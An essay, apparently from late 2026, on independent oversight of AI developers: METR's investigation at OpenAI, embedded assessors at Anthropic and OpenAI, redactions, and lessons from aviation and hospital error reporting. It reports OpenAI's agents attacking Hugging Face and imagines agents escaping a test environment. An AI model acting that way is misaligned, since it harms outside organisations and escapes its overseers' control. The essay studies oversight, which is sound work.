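After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI agreed to an outside assessment of its models' behaviour. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's account in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

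OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the contractor, Greenblatt, also says OpenAI set that period. The investigators still produced 91 pages, while OpenAI's own report, which also covered what happened before and after that week, had 37.

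Redaction was a minor problem here. METR stated that, apart from the cases noted in its text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The narrow scope mattered more because, although many of the key events fell within that week, studying what models did in July cannot explain why executives, months earlier, had answered a warning about monitoring by pointing to the release schedule. The reasons for that answer may well include a root cause in METR's sense.

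A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an American air crash, by law if necessary. The comparison fairly describes what was missing, because METR could only ask for the kind of testimony and documents that the board can compel. But no law required OpenAI to give any outsider access, and the public had an outside account within about six weeks of the attack.

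### Employee-like access at Anthropic

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic gave the company more control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned an earlier risk report, the reviewers received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

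Anthropic deserves credit for not using its veto on the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. But a vetoed review would never be published, so published reviews cannot show how often companies use their vetoes. The formal terms therefore matter even when the company behaves well.

Those terms changed in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic's stated reason was that it wants to be accountable but cannot publish material that is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions but gave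 up its veto.

METR was already working on a much larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the assessment lasted 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

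The access did lead METR to publish a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic would have left that out. In May, METR (2026) had also published its original and updated reviews of an earlier risk report and described the differences, so readers could see how its opinion had changed.

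Outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic for the full text. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on 4 December, accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calling it a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish material but does not prevent a company from showing it to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic had in effect accepted this reasoning when it gave METR access, though each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

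The redactions would do less damage if assessors had settled methods. A financial auditor applies known rules to a company's accounts, so a reader who trusts the rules can accept the result without seeing every invoice. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies because nobody has an established way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and that standards cannot develop from judgments nobody can inspect. Cotra was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity. METR said that much of the redacted evidence from Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have read it differently.

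A harsher critic, SE Gyges (2026), objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* to Amodei's comparison of embedded assessors with the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated a client would generally have to step aside.

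METR's own position is fairly close to this. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, written well before the 2026 arrangements, says that METR had not intended to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. The criticism therefore applies less to METR's work than to any company that invites the public to treat that work as supervision. Stricter rules on friendships would be hard to apply soon, because the people who know how to test frontier models mostly know one another.

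Government assessors can depend on developers' permission too. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute in September 2026. The institute could not insist that it do so. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute might not get new models from either company. The refusal did not end the relationship, as White's letter in December described Anthropic's work with the institute as continuing and important.

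### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

OpenAI chose the training run that METR will study, but METR sets its own priorities within that run, according to OpenAI's description in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz considers this closer to contract work than to assessment. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

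Transluce published its terms in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will have six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Transluce takes no payment. It needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends and for any further access. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it will give the unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

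| Assessment | Who sets the scope | Who can redact or delay | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | METR, with the companies' agreement | Each company could redact its own information or leave, but not block the report | METR's donors, with free model access from the companies |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI set the period | OpenAI could redact | METR's donors |
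| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Anthropic gave access for one subject, the speed-up of its research | Anthropic could redact any private information | METR's donors |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Both agreed on it, and OpenAI decides on extra access | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models | Transluce, while OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |

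Apollo Research has the longest placement. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. The rule keeps office rumours out of a technical report, but it can also keep out the reasons for a decision. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager cut a test from three weeks to one because of a launch date. The logs may show a one-week test without showing why it was cut, and readers would need to know why to judge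 whether it will happen again.

Employees may also hesitate to talk to the assessors. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation if someone the company has not approved in advance contacts them. This rule would deter employees at any company, and OpenAI had dismissed its technical contact for METR only weeks before. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

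OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These points are reasonable for a pilot, but the programme still isn't what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz comes to a similar conclusion but welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up.

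Within three weeks, Apollo was complaining about its access. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. It is too early to tell who is right. The disagreement came out in December, before the final report, because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions it works under.

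### NASA and the pilots

An embedded assessor finds mistakes that other people have made. Aviation has spent 50 years persuading people to report their own.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

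Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew describes what went wrong. NASA's analysts study the report and remove anything that could identify the sender. They return the slip that carries the sender's name, stamped with the date, and keep no copy. The FAA may still find out about the mistake in some other way and record a violation, but under its Advisory Circular 00-46 it will not impose a fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

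- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unfit to hold a licence.
- The FAA has not found the person to have committed another violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they learned of it or should have done.

If there is a 5 per cent chance that the FAA will notice a pilot's wrong altitude, and a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000 in lost pay, the protection is worth $1,000 and takes perhaps half an hour of writing. The conditions also protect the public from pilots who break rules on purpose or repeatedly.

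NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The number of reports shows that aviation workers trust the system, but it cannot be used to calculate how many crashes the system has prevented, because flying has become safer for many other reasons, such as better cockpit warning equipment. NASA also cautions against using the reports to estimate how common an error is, since people choose what to report.

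### A hospital that admitted its errors

Hospitals have a stronger reason than pilots to stay quiet, because an admission can become evidence in an expensive lawsuit. In 2001, the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients when its own investigation found that a medical error had harmed them, and offering them compensation. It still defended care that it believed had been good.

Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) reported in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters after the programme began, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and total liability costs fell by about 59 per cent.

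The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period, so the programme may explain only part of the improvement. In 2018, Kachalia and a different group of colleagues published a study that compared four Massachusetts hospitals running similar programmes with other hospitals. The programmes were associated with better trends in new claims and legal defence costs at some of the four hospitals, and with no worsening at any of them. The safest conclusion is that admitting errors did not cause the surge in lawsuits that hospital lawyers feared. Neither study measured whether patients suffered fewer errors afterwards.

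### Whether AI has the same conditions

The Michigan approach depends on most patients knowing that something has gone wrong. Suppose that errors injure 100 patients. If the hospital says nothing, 20 of them sue and receive $200,000 each, or $4 million. If it admits the errors, 60 accept an average of $50,000, or $3 million, so admitting them is cheaper. Now suppose that hiring software wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants. If the employer says nothing, two of them find out and receive $200,000 each, or $400,000. If it tells all 1,000 and 600 accept $5,000 each, it pays $3 million, more than seven times as much.

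An aviation-style reporting scheme needs a penalty that someone can promise to waive. The FAA can choose not to suspend a pilot's licence, but AI engineers have no equivalent licence. They fear dismissal, and their companies fear private lawsuits. A government agency cannot prevent either just by changing its enforcement policy. A legislature could do more, for example by keeping incident reports out of court or making it illegal to dismiss the people who file them.

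Anonymity is also harder to protect at frontier developers. Once NASA removes a pilot's name and airline from a report, it could describe any of thousands of flights. If someone reported that a thousand agents had escaped a test environment during an unusual experiment, most experts could guess the company, and the person's colleagues could guess who wrote the report.

The schemes that now collect reports of AI incidents offer little protection to those who report. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, draws heavily on news stories, so failures usually enter it after journalists have covered them. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and from January 2027 the state's emergency office must publish an anonymised annual summary. That resembles NASA's practice, but the law also lets officials pass the reports to other state agencies,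 and it gives developers no immunity for what they disclose. A company's lawyer would therefore have good reason to keep the report as short as the law permits.

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced that its members had agreed to share information privately with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. METR also plays a small part of NASA's role, since some of the incidents it analysed for its Frontier Risk Report came from companies that had reported them privately, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR cannot punish companies, which makes it easier for them to confide in, but it cannot offer them immunity either, and each company decides what to tell it.

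Protected reporting would probably suit deployers better than frontier developers. Thousands of retailers, banks and hospitals use similar systems and make similar mistakes, so a neutral body could remove the names from reports and still publish something useful. A tester who found that a chatbot leaked addresses could warn other retailers that had connected the same model to their customer records in the same way. The data protection authority would first have to promise credibly not to fine retailers for honest mistakes that they reported promptly and repaired.
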